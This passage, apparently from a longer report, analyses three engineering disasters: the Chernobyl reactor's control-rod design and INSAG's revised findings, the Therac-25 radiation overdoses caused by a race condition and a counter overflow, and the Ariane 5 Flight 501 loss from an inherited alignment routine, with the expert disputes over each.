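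The fuel was near the end of its first cycle, and only one fixed absorber remained, so the void coefficient was strongly positive. The water entering the core was within about 3 °C of boiling, and the core contained very little steam. A small rise in power could therefore turn a lot of water into steam.

The test began at 1:23:04, when the crew cut off steam to the turbine. Thirty-six seconds later they pressed the emergency shutdown button. Power shifted to the bottom of the core and climbed past 530 MW within about three seconds. Fuel there overheated, broke up and hit the water, producing a burst of steam that ruptured the channels. The space around the core could withstand about two channels bursting. Pressure from further ruptures lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining channels and jammed the rods about halfway down.

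### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

Volkov named the rods and the void coefficient as the cause in a letter to his institute's director on 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion. By the end of the month a group of experts at the power ministry had reached much the same view. According to Chernobyl NPP, the government commission also recognised the reactor's faults that May, but the public heard only the commission's criticism of the plant's managers.

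At the IAEA's review meeting in Vienna in August, Soviet scientists attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. They did not mention the positive scram effect. INSAG, which had no independent evidence and found the explanation plausible, relied on it in its first report, INSAG-1, that September.

Analysts elsewhere then had trouble reproducing the surge in computer simulations, because the void coefficient seemed too small to cause it with the power distribution that the Soviet scientists had described. Some of them, apparently in the West first, looked for another cause and arrived at the graphite ends of the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, and INSAG revised its findings in 1992.

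| Event | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | Broke the safety rules | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | Broke the rules | The chief engineer could approve it and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines | That shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
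| Fall in power to 30 MW | Operator error | Cause unknown |
| Margin below 15 rods | Broke the rules | Still broke the rules, but mattered more than INSAG had thought, because of the shutdown system and the void coefficient |

Some of these points remain open. Chernobyl NPP still describes the fall in power as an operator's mistake, for example.

INSAG now gave much more weight to the design, but it still faulted the crew. It called some of their actions "most ill judged" and objected above all that they had changed the test on the spot when the reactor did not behave as planned. It also widened its criticism of poor "safety culture", a term it had coined in 1986, to include the designers, the ministries and a regulator with little independence. The IAEA's director general counted the neglect of the lessons of Three Mile Island among the Soviet failings.

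### What started the surge

INSAG wrote that nobody knows for certain what set off the surge. It thought reactivity rose somewhat as four of the eight pumps slowed during the test, because less water reached the core and more steam formed, and that the rods then probably added a decisive amount. Shteynberg's commission thought the rods started the surge. In the 36 seconds before the crew pressed the shutdown button, the flow of water fell by only 10 to 15%, and no instrument reading required them to act. In both Soviet and American calculations, the extra steam made a negligible difference. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute compared 13 proposed explanations, including sabotage and a hydrogen explosion, with the recorded data, and only the effect of the rods' graphite sections fitted.

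The reactor's design institute disagreed. Its 1990 calculations confirmed that the rods would push power towards the bottom of the core, but showed a surge too weak to damage the fuel unless something else contributed, such as pumps circulating steam. The institute had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and a separate analysis involving the pumps' designers found that the pumps had kept delivering water. Still, the records are not enough to determine whether the rods alone could have destroyed the reactor. The main recording program did not log power or reactivity, and the best available model had to start from readings taken more than a minute before the surge. In that model, changing the assumed distribution of power by up to 20% raised the number of fuel assemblies reaching the point of destruction from 5 to 40. Since three or four bursting assemblies were enough to wreck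 the reactor, a modest error in the starting conditions could change the conclusion about the rods.

Dyatlov, who received a severe radiation dose that night and then spent almost four years in prison, attacked INSAG-7 in a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that the crew had pressed the shutdown button in calm conditions, simply to shut down the reactor after the test, and that pressing it caused the power surge. He also named two other witnesses. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why the crew pressed the button.

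Dyatlov also objected to INSAG's statement that boiling began at or near the bottom of the core. He replied that the high flow raised the pressure there, and with it the boiling point, so boiling began near the top. The commission's report, printed in the same volume, supports him on this. It also supports his complaint that INSAG wrongly described the reactor's overall response to rising power as negative in normal operation. Measurements above half power had already found it positive with well-burned fuel.

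His defence of the crew over the low margin is weaker. He calculated that the drop from 15 rods to 8 changed the void effect by only about 0.14 percentage points, against an existing effect of 2.5 to 3%. That may be right for the void effect, but the same seven rods made the difference between a shutdown that slowly reduced reactivity and one that first increased it. He would answer, correctly, that a properly designed shutdown system works wherever the rods are.

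The dispute over the first seconds does not affect the case against the design. INSAG wrote that it "does not really matter" whether the rods were the final cause of the reactor's destruction, because they could have been. The commission described how the same danger could arise without rule-breaking. After a disturbance on the grid, the automatic controls might cut a reactor from full power to 200 or 300 MW. About an hour later, xenon could have brought the margin below 15, and shutting down might then have destroyed the reactor. The procedures required operators to shut down at that point, so a crew that noticed the low margin and followed the rules would have pressed the same shutdown button.

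The designers announced their main remedies less than six weeks after the accident, which suggests that they already knew what was wrong. INSAG later heard that the plants had fitted new rods without the lower column of water, put extra fixed absorbers in the cores and installed a fast shutdown system that acts within 2.5 seconds. Control rooms also gained a numerical display of the margin, and operators now had to shut down at 30 rods instead of 15.

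## 1985–1987: the Therac-25 software faults

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died of the effects. Even the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), apparently did not know of the two software faults that investigators eventually identified, whereas the managers at Chernobyl had at least received a letter about the rods.

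No official body ever investigated the accidents as a whole. Most of what the public knows comes from Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They worked from lawsuits, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AECL, the manufacturer, treated the software as proprietary, so they had to reconstruct its design from the company's documents.

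### Two beams and a turntable

A medical accelerator speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Electrons treat only fairly shallow tissue, so for deeper tumours the machine fires them at a target, which produces X rays. The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X rays, so a hospital did not need to buy two machines.

In electron mode, the beam current was low, and magnets swept the beam across the treatment area to spread it to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them. To get a useful dose through the filter, the machine needed about 100 times as much current as in electron mode.

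A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. One position held the scanning magnets, another held the target and filter, and a third held a mirror. With the mirror in place, a light showed the operator where the beam would land, and the machine was not supposed to fire. The computer moved the turntable and checked its position using signals from three microswitches.

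If the machine fired the X-ray current with the turntable in either of the other positions, a concentrated stream of electrons reached the patient without passing through a target or filter. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. Simulations of one Therac-25 accident put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across.

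### The six accidents

AECL installed 11 Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Not established |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November | Not established |
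| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, later minor disability | Not established |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later | Missed edit |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later | Missed edit |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already had terminal cancer; died in April of complications related to the overdose | Skipped position check |

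The dose figures are estimates. Clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses because the software started the beam at different pulse rates on different machines.

AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a microswitch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. The company changed the way the switches reported the turntable's position and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". In its final report to the FDA, AECL admitted that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner think software was probably responsible, because the machine's behaviour and the injuries resembled those in the Yakima accident of January 1987.

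When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff doubted that the machine had caused it, partly because AECL said it had just made the machine much safer. They X-rayed the woman's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In February 1986, AECL wrote to the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then the company had already recalled the machines over the Hamilton accident, and the Marietta patient had filed a lawsuit. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA, so the clinics learned of one another's accidents mostly by talking among themselves.

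### Tyler: an edit within eight seconds

The operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was experienced and typed quickly. On 21 March 1986 she entered a patient's prescription and noticed that she had typed "x" for X ray instead of "e" for electron. Most of her patients received X rays, so it was a common slip. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. AECL had added this shortcut before installing the first machine, because operators had complained that entering a treatment took too long. The screen showed "beam ready", and she pressed "B" to turn the beam on.

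The program ran several tasks at once, which communicated by reading and writing the same variables in memory. Nothing reliably prevented one task from acting on a value that another was about to change. Programmers call this a *race condition*, an error in which the result depends on which task acts first.

The keyboard handler task stored the chosen mode and energy in a two-byte variable, MEOS (mode/energy offset). The Hand task read one byte and turned the turntable to match. The Datent (data entry) routine read the other byte, looked up the beam settings, and then called Magnet, which took about 8 seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam.

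During those 8 seconds, Magnet repeatedly called a delay routine, Ptime, which was also supposed to detect the operator's edits. But Ptime checked for edits only while a flag showed that the magnets were being set. It cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so it missed any edits made during the rest of the 8 seconds.

| Time | What the operator did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Had entered "x" by mistake | Datent loaded the X-ray settings from MEOS and called Magnet |
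| Within 8 seconds | Moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen | The keyboard handler set a flag meaning that data entry was complete; Ptime finished its first run and stopped looking for edits |
| Still within 8 seconds | Moved up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line | The keyboard handler wrote electron mode into MEOS; Hand took the turntable position from the new value |
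| About 8 seconds | Waited for the machine | Magnet finished; Datent found the data-entry flag set, changed the phase variable Tphase from 1 to 3, and did not run again |
| Afterwards | Saw "beam ready" and pressed "B" | The beam came on with X-ray settings and the turntable in the electron position |

Only the 8-second interval is documented, so the middle rows show the order of events without exact times. The screen correctly showed electron mode throughout the last two steps. The program never compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.

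To fix the fault, AECL moved the instruction that cleared the magnet flag to the end of Magnet, so that Ptime would keep checking for edits. The data-entry flag showed only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, so AECL also added a variable that recorded whether the cursor was still there.

### Malfunction 54

After a moment, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, but neither the sheet nor the hospital's manuals gave more detail. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose had been too high or too low. In *Medical Devices*, a revised account of the accidents, Leveson (1995) adds that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work.

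The dose display was a misleading status indicator, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. It showed 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested, although the actual dose was enormous. The beam was so intense that it saturated the ion chambers, the instruments that measured it, and they gave a low reading.

The machine had also classed the problem as a "treatment pause", which let the operator resume by pressing "P" up to five times before a full reset was needed. She pressed it at once. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to believe it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient. She could not see or hear the man in the shielded treatment room because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He was getting up from the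 table to find help when the beam struck him again.

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not produce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled that when he asked about other overexposures, AECL staff told him they knew of none. They suggested that the patient might have received an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found no electrical fault. The hospital returned the machine to service on 7 April.

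Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning for help. Hager took the machine out of service and asked her to show him what she had done. After many attempts they found that the error depended on how fast she made the edit. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the error at will. He first measured a dose of about 804 rads, but his instrument had saturated, and after adjusting it he measured more than 4,000.

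An AECL engineer telephoned the next day and said he could not reproduce the fault. After Hager told him to type quickly, AECL produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the center of the beam. The cancer center had treated more than 500 patients over two years before fast typing triggered an accident there. Engineers checking a machine carefully have little reason to type as fast as an operator who has entered the same form hundreds of times.

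As its first remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals on 15 April, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open, but it did not explain why. The FDA complained that the letter did "not describe the defect nor the hazards" and made AECL send another.

### Yakima: a counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, a patient at Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in all. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check that the patient was lying in the right place. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the X-ray position, and turned on the beam. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror still in its path. After five or six seconds the machine paused, showing no dose, and the operator pressed "P" to continue.

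After the operator entered a prescription, a routine called Set-Up Test ran repeatedly until the machine was ready. Each time, it added 1 to a variable called Class3. If Class3 was not zero, a second routine, Lmtchk, called a third, Chkcol, to check the turntable's position. If the turntable was in the wrong place, Chkcol set one bit of a variable called F$mal, and Set-Up Test blocked the treatment.

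Class3 was one byte long, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero. On every 256th run, Lmtchk found zero, skipped the position check, and left F$mal showing no fault with the turntable. The Yakima operator gave the "set" command when Class3 was zero, and the software let the treatment proceed before the turntable had moved.

Set-Up Test ran several hundred times while the operator set up a patient, so the counter would usually pass through zero at least once. The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once each time, the program skipped the check for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds.

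Suppose that each "set" command has a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with zero. The chance of at least one coincidence in 100 commands is then 1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 32%, and it passes 50% at 178 commands. Skipping the check could cause an overdose only if the turntable was also out of position at that moment. The chance that a command would injure someone was therefore presumably much lower than 1 in 256, since otherwise the 11 machines would probably have injured more patients.

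AECL could not reproduce the fault by running the machine. Its engineers spent a week examining the hardware before they turned to the program and found the counter. AECL then changed Set-Up Test to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each run instead of adding 1.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

AECL and a French company, CGR, had built an earlier machine, the Therac-20, by adding a computer to a CGR accelerator that already worked without one. The computer made the machine more convenient, but the original interlocks stayed in place. Independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe settings.

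AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and gave software many of the jobs that hardware interlocks had done. It also reused routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reuse until after the Tyler accidents, when a physicist found the same software error in a Therac-20.

Frank Borger was a physicist at a University of Chicago centre that used its Therac-20 for teaching. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran for months without trouble. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented and found that certain ways of editing a prescription blew fuses. Students made more mistakes than experienced operators and corrected them in unusual ways. The protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so nobody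 was hurt.

The Therac-20's fuses protected patients, but they also made the error look like a minor electrical nuisance. The trouble had gone on since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody traced it to the software until people had died in Texas. The Therac-20's good record was therefore partly due to its circuits. The Therac-25 reused the code, including the error, without that protection, so an error in one program could directly harm the patient. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket later made a similar mistake.

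The Vancouver clinic added its own interlock as a backup to check the current in the electron gun, but AECL called it redundant. In September 1985, after the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and that November Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. AECL had still not installed it when the last four patients were injured.

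### A safety analysis without software errors

In March 1983, AECL carried out a fault tree safety analysis of the Therac-25 that excluded any programming errors remaining after testing. Its stated assumptions were that extensive testing had reduced such errors and that software does not wear out. It counted computer errors only if they came from faulty components or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

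The Tyler and Yakima errors were systematic design errors, present in the program from the start, so the fact that software does not wear out did not prevent them. The fault tree assigned a probability of 1 in 100 billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 in a billion to "Computer selects wrong mode". The report contained no justification for either figure.

AECL's testing was also weaker than its assumptions implied. One programmer had written the software in assembly language over several years, with very little documentation. Engineers did a "small amount" of testing on a simulator and the rest on the whole machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

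The FDA did not examine the Therac-25's design before the machine went on sale. FDA rules for this kind of equipment required AECL only to show that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. That comparison was a poor guide to the machine's safety because AECL had moved so much of its protection from hardware to software.

In her 1995 account, Leveson calls the software "highly reliable" because it had worked tens of thousands of times before anyone received an overdose. AECL concluded that the software was safe. Leveson also calls the design untestable, because standard methods would most likely have missed the errors that caused the accidents.

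### Why fixing the bugs was not enough

Leveson and Turner warn that "focusing on particular software bugs is not the way to make a safe system". The Yakima accident supports this warning, because it was caused by a different error from the one at Tyler. Soon afterwards, the FDA listed two more hazards. If an operator pressed "B" and then used certain cursor keys to try to edit the prescription, pressing the cursor key started the beam. If a prescription called for a very low dose, the software could replace it with a preset value without telling the operator. In June 1987, AECL's new safety analysis identified four more potentially hazardous parts of the system that its repair plan did not cover.

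Without the counter error, the Yakima patient would arguably have received his intended 86 rads, and Leveson and Turner accept that coding errors contributed to the accidents. They object to naming software as *the* cause because that leaves only two ways to prevent the next accident, writing perfect programs or using none, and they consider both conclusions too pessimistic. They also blame the removal of the interlocks, AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries, its poor software practices and its unrealistic estimates of risk. AECL could have changed all of these before anyone knew about Class3.

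In February 1987, US and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final repair plan, approved that summer, corrected the known errors, replaced the cryptic messages and prevented operators from resuming treatment just by pressing "P" after a dose malfunction. It also added a sensor that independently measured the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse. According to an FDA report, AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 Yakima accident, but nine months later AECL had not installed them.

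Ed Miller, the FDA's director of standards enforcement, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

### Leveson's assessment thirty years later

In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson reviewed what industry had learned from the accidents and found little progress. Engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software in aircraft, power plants and medical devices, and where interlocks remained, software often controlled them. Companies still assumed that reused software was safe. While reviewing newer equipment, she had seen systems that let an operator turn off an alarm without showing the next operator that it was off.

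She wrote that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its specification asked and the specification was wrong. The Therac-25 was unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. Most safety standards still concentrated on checking that a program met its requirements, which does not detect requirements that are themselves dangerous.

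Leveson was harshest about numerical risk assessments. She wrote that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used such an assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. Her evidence covers only systems that had accidents, so it cannot show how often the assessments were right. Her stronger, narrower argument is that engineers who knew enough about a particular software error to estimate its chance of causing harm would know enough to fix it.

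She offered the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as an alternative. It bases safety decisions on verifiable facts and does not allow the use of probabilities of future events. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before it created SUBSAFE in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered.

In 1993 Leveson and Turner called the FDA's response to the accidents impressive, but by 2017 Leveson thought its follow-through had been weak. She wrote that, with medical accelerators, the agency put more effort into collecting reports of injuries than into preventing them.

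## 1996: the inherited alignment software on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up over French Guiana on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. Its engines and navigation sensors were working normally. Both navigation units had shut themselves down, as their specification required, when a number in a routine that Ariane 5 did not need grew too large. Ariane 5 had inherited the routine from the older Ariane 4, where it had done no harm, much as the Therac-25 inherited code from the Therac-20.

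The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which published its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions 1996), that July. The report's critics accept the sequence of events it established but dispute what to call the cause. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann 1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, plus a year's delay to the programme.

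### A routine for an interrupted countdown

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems to track its orientation and velocity. Each had a computer that calculated these from the readings of laser gyroscopes, which sensed rotation, and accelerometers, which sensed changes in speed. The rocket's main computer used the results to swivel the nozzles of the main engine and the two boosters. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a standby with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby at once.

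Before launch, each unit has to work out which way it is facing, a process called alignment. While the rocket stands on the pad, the unit uses gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find north. The routine assumes that the rocket is not moving, so in flight it treats real movement as sensor error, and its results are meaningless.

On Ariane 4, the alignment routine kept running after liftoff so that controllers could restart a stopped countdown without realigning the units from scratch. Realigning them took 45 minutes or more, which could use up a short launch window. The units switched to flight mode nine seconds before launch, and five seconds before launch the rocket began operations that took several hours to reset. Controllers might have to stop the countdown between those two points. The designers kept the routine running for 50 seconds after the start of flight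 mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back full control. The feature was used once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and no use for the feature. The engineers kept it so the two rockets would share software. The Board presumed that they saw no reason to alter a program that worked well on Ariane 4.

### Thirty-seven seconds

The alignment routine calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The software then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be very large, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only range from −32,768 to 32,767.

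Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4 and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The horizontal bias passed the limit, the conversion failed, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure to the main computer, storing the details in permanent memory and shutting down its processor.

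| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | What happened |
|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units entered flight mode, with the alignment routine set to run for 50 more seconds |
| About 7 | The rocket lifted off |
| 36.7 | The conversion failed in the standby unit, which shut down |
| About 0.05 seconds later | The conversion failed in the active unit, which also shut down and sent out diagnostic data |
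| Immediately afterwards | The main computer read the diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred |
| 39 | The rocket, now flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, broke up and destroyed itself as designed |
| About 47 | The alignment routine would have stopped |

The routine thus had about ten seconds left to run when it brought down the rocket. The radio link carried failure details only from whichever unit stopped first, so investigators needed the other unit's memory. They recovered both units from the mangrove swamp and savanna where the debris fell, and the data stored in them matched the code.

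The overflow was a systematic design error, so the same value shut down both units, the standby first, though neither had a hardware fault. The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down is a sensible response to such a failure, because a unit with a damaged processor should leave the work to its twin. It cannot be undone in flight, since a restarted unit has no practical way to recalculate its orientation.

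### Seven variables, four checks

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. Checking each one would have used processor time, and the project aimed to keep the workload of the unit's computer at or below 80%. They examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

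The article *bogues de logiciel et bogues de management 737 max et autres catastrophes*, on a French community website, reproduces the code for the simple check that protected the corresponding vertical value. If the number was above 32,767, the program stored 32,767, and if it was below −32,768, it stored −32,768. The same check on the horizontal bias would have put a wrong value into a routine whose results had no use in flight, so the rocket would probably have carried on.

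The engineers seem to have been right about Ariane 4 without having shown it. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, considered their reasoning right for that rocket and thought it legitimate to leave out a check on something that analysis has ruled out. The Board agreed that the value could not have reached the limit on Ariane 4, but it found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables. Nobody had fully worked out what values the horizontal bias might take if the routine kept running after lift-off.

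Partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect, but nothing in the source code explained why. The Board concluded that the quantity of project documents had obscured the assumption from outside reviewers, "though not deliberately". A few engineers had therefore known about the behaviour and judged it harmless, but people working on the next rocket were unlikely to find the record they left.

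### Why the tests missed it

The supplier tested the inertial units rigorously against vibration and other environmental conditions, beyond the levels expected on Ariane 5. It never ran them through the Ariane 5 countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. The supplier tested against the unit's specification, and the partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory out of it.

A test bench cannot reproduce the acceleration of a launch, but engineers can feed the unit simulated accelerometer signals that match the predicted flight while a turntable imitates the rocket's rotation. The Board found that this test would have exposed the failure if the supplier had run it or the customer had required it for acceptance.

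The second chance came in closed-loop simulations of complete flights at the prime contractor's test facility. The main computer's steering commands altered the simulated flight, which in turn determined the computer's next readings. Engineers ran many of these simulations, covering the planned trajectory, variations in the rocket and the atmosphere, and equipment failures. They used much of the real equipment but replaced the two inertial units with software models. They used the real units only to check electrical connections and basic communication.

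The project had first planned to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 it changed its mind, for four reasons:

- The units should already have passed full qualification on their own.
- The facility's electronics could not produce signals precise enough to test the navigation software in the main computer.
- Engineers could simulate failures of the units only with a model.
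- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which would complicate the connection and might cost further precision.

The Board accepted all four as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. A system test should also show that the equipment works together in its new application, and the Board would have given up some accuracy to achieve that, since engineers could demonstrate the precision of the guidance by analysis. It considered simulators a reasonable substitute only after a careful check that earlier tests had covered everything, and the earlier tests of the inertial units had not included an Ariane 5 flight.

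| Test | Real inertial software | Ariane 5 trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's tests of the units | Yes | No |
| Closed-loop simulations before launch | No | Yes |
| The flight of 4 June 1996 | Yes | Yes |
| Simulations by investigators afterwards | Yes | Yes |

The rocket's normal trajectory triggered the failure, so a single test of the real software on that trajectory would have exposed it. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the real software with the recorded trajectory. Le Lann called the launch a "rather costly" continuation of an incomplete testing procedure.

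Design reviews, which involved all the main partners and some outside experts, were the last safeguard. The reviewers had dealt with thousands of problems during the programme, but they did not fully analyse the limits of the alignment software or notice that the tests could not reveal them.

### A software error or a system error?

The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". It also recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct, and criticised the opposite assumption.

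Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought this blamed the wrong people. The programmers could not determine how large the horizontal bias might become, because that depended on how the rocket flew, and nobody had told them. If the designers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16 bits for the result, he argued, the rocket would have failed in the same way and the Board would have had to call it a hardware error. In his view the faults came earlier, in specifying what Ariane 5 needed, choosing the arrangement of computers and deciding how many bits each value required.

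His remedy was to write a complete specification for the whole system and prove that the design met it before anyone built a part. The specification would have listed every quantity that depended on the outside world, so somebody would have had to ask a flight engineer for the range of horizontal velocity on Ariane 5. It would also have stated when each task should run, so alignment would have ended at lift-off. He also objected to the two identical units, arguing that without a proof that the design contained no errors, the backup had to have a different design.

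Le Lann was promoting his own method, and he overstated his disagreement with the Board. He wrote that the Board had ignored the weakness of identical backups, but it pointed out in its report that losing a software function was dangerous because both units ran the same software. He also claimed that its recommendations were almost entirely about software engineering, but they included tests of the complete system, trajectory data in specifications, and clearer authority among the partners. His argument is strongest on the system's architecture. The Board did not recommend a second unit of a different design, and the agencies noted in their statement, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), that the report did not implicate the architecture. If the agencies had corrected only this overflow, the next systematic error could have stopped both units again.

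The disagreement affects where engineers would look for similar mistakes. Those looking for software errors would inspect the conversion code, which did what the programmers intended. Under Le Lann's approach, they would ask which other values engineers had reused from Ariane 4 without checking them against Ariane 5. The Board's instruction to identify every implicit assumption about the values of quantities is close to his approach.

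### The argument over contracts

Jézéquel and Meyer classed the accident as a "reuse specification error". The 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document, and nothing in the code warned anyone reusing it. They recommended Design by Contract, a method in which programmers write into each piece of code the conditions its inputs must satisfy. For the failed conversion, the condition would have been a maximum value for the horizontal bias. They argued that a competent quality team would have checked this condition against Ariane 5 and found the mismatch, and that the method would "probably" have prevented the crash. Meyer's company sold Eiffel, a programming language built around such conditions.

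Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He went through the steps that had to succeed before a written condition could save the rocket. The developers had considered an overflow improbable, so they might not have written the condition. The supplier's reviewers did not have the Ariane 5 trajectory. The prime contractor had it but had agreed to leave it out of the specification, so its reviewers would have had to question their own side's decision. Checking the condition during tests would not have helped either, because no test of the real unit used the Ariane 5 trajectory.

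Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed condition. It checked the integer, but the failure occurred during the conversion to an integer, before the check would have run. It also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure. These are slips in a two-page magazine column, but they support his point that people can write the protective condition wrongly too. He preferred testing the integrated system, which would have caught the error without any change to the code.

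Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, in which the failed code was written, thought that almost any extra care would have prevented the crash, including a proof of correctness or a systematic code review. He supported clear interface requirements but found the claim for Eiffel unconvincing, because "no language can force people to do things right". Jézéquel then conceded that contracts were neither necessary nor sufficient, and said that engineers must check a component's specification before reusing it. That is a much safer claim than the original one, that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash, and Garlington's objections do not apply to it.

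### What each remedy would have caught

| Remedy | Effect on this flight |
|---|---|
| Switch off alignment at lift-off (Inquiry Board) | Prevents the failure, because the conversion never runs in flight |
| Keep sending the best available data after an exception (Inquiry Board) | Probably saves the rocket, because the sensors were healthy |
| Test the unit with simulated Ariane 5 signals (Inquiry Board) | Exposes the failure before launch |
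| Put the real units in the closed-loop simulations (Inquiry Board) | Could have exposed the failure |
| State the conditions on inputs in the code (Jézéquel and Meyer) | Exposes the mismatch if the condition is right and a reviewer compares it with the trajectory |
| List every outside quantity and its range (Le Lann) | Forces somebody to ask how fast Ariane 5 will travel |
| Use a backup of a different design (Le Lann) | Keeps one unit working, provided that it does not have the same limit |
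| Add a third identical unit | None, because it stops too |
| Separate error messages from flight data (Le Lann) | None by his own account, because the main computer still has no guidance |

Switching off alignment and continuing to send data make the error harmless even if nobody discovers it beforehand. A backup of a different design could do the same. The tests, the written conditions and Le Lann's list of quantities help only if somebody runs the right test or puts two pieces of information together.

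The specification of the inertial unit stated what the unit had to do, but not the restrictions that resulted from the way it was built. The Board proposed listing such restrictions in a *declaration of limitation*, which it wrote "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device" and would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. It also recommended that project teams make all such restrictions explicit to the people who review each item of equipment that contains software.

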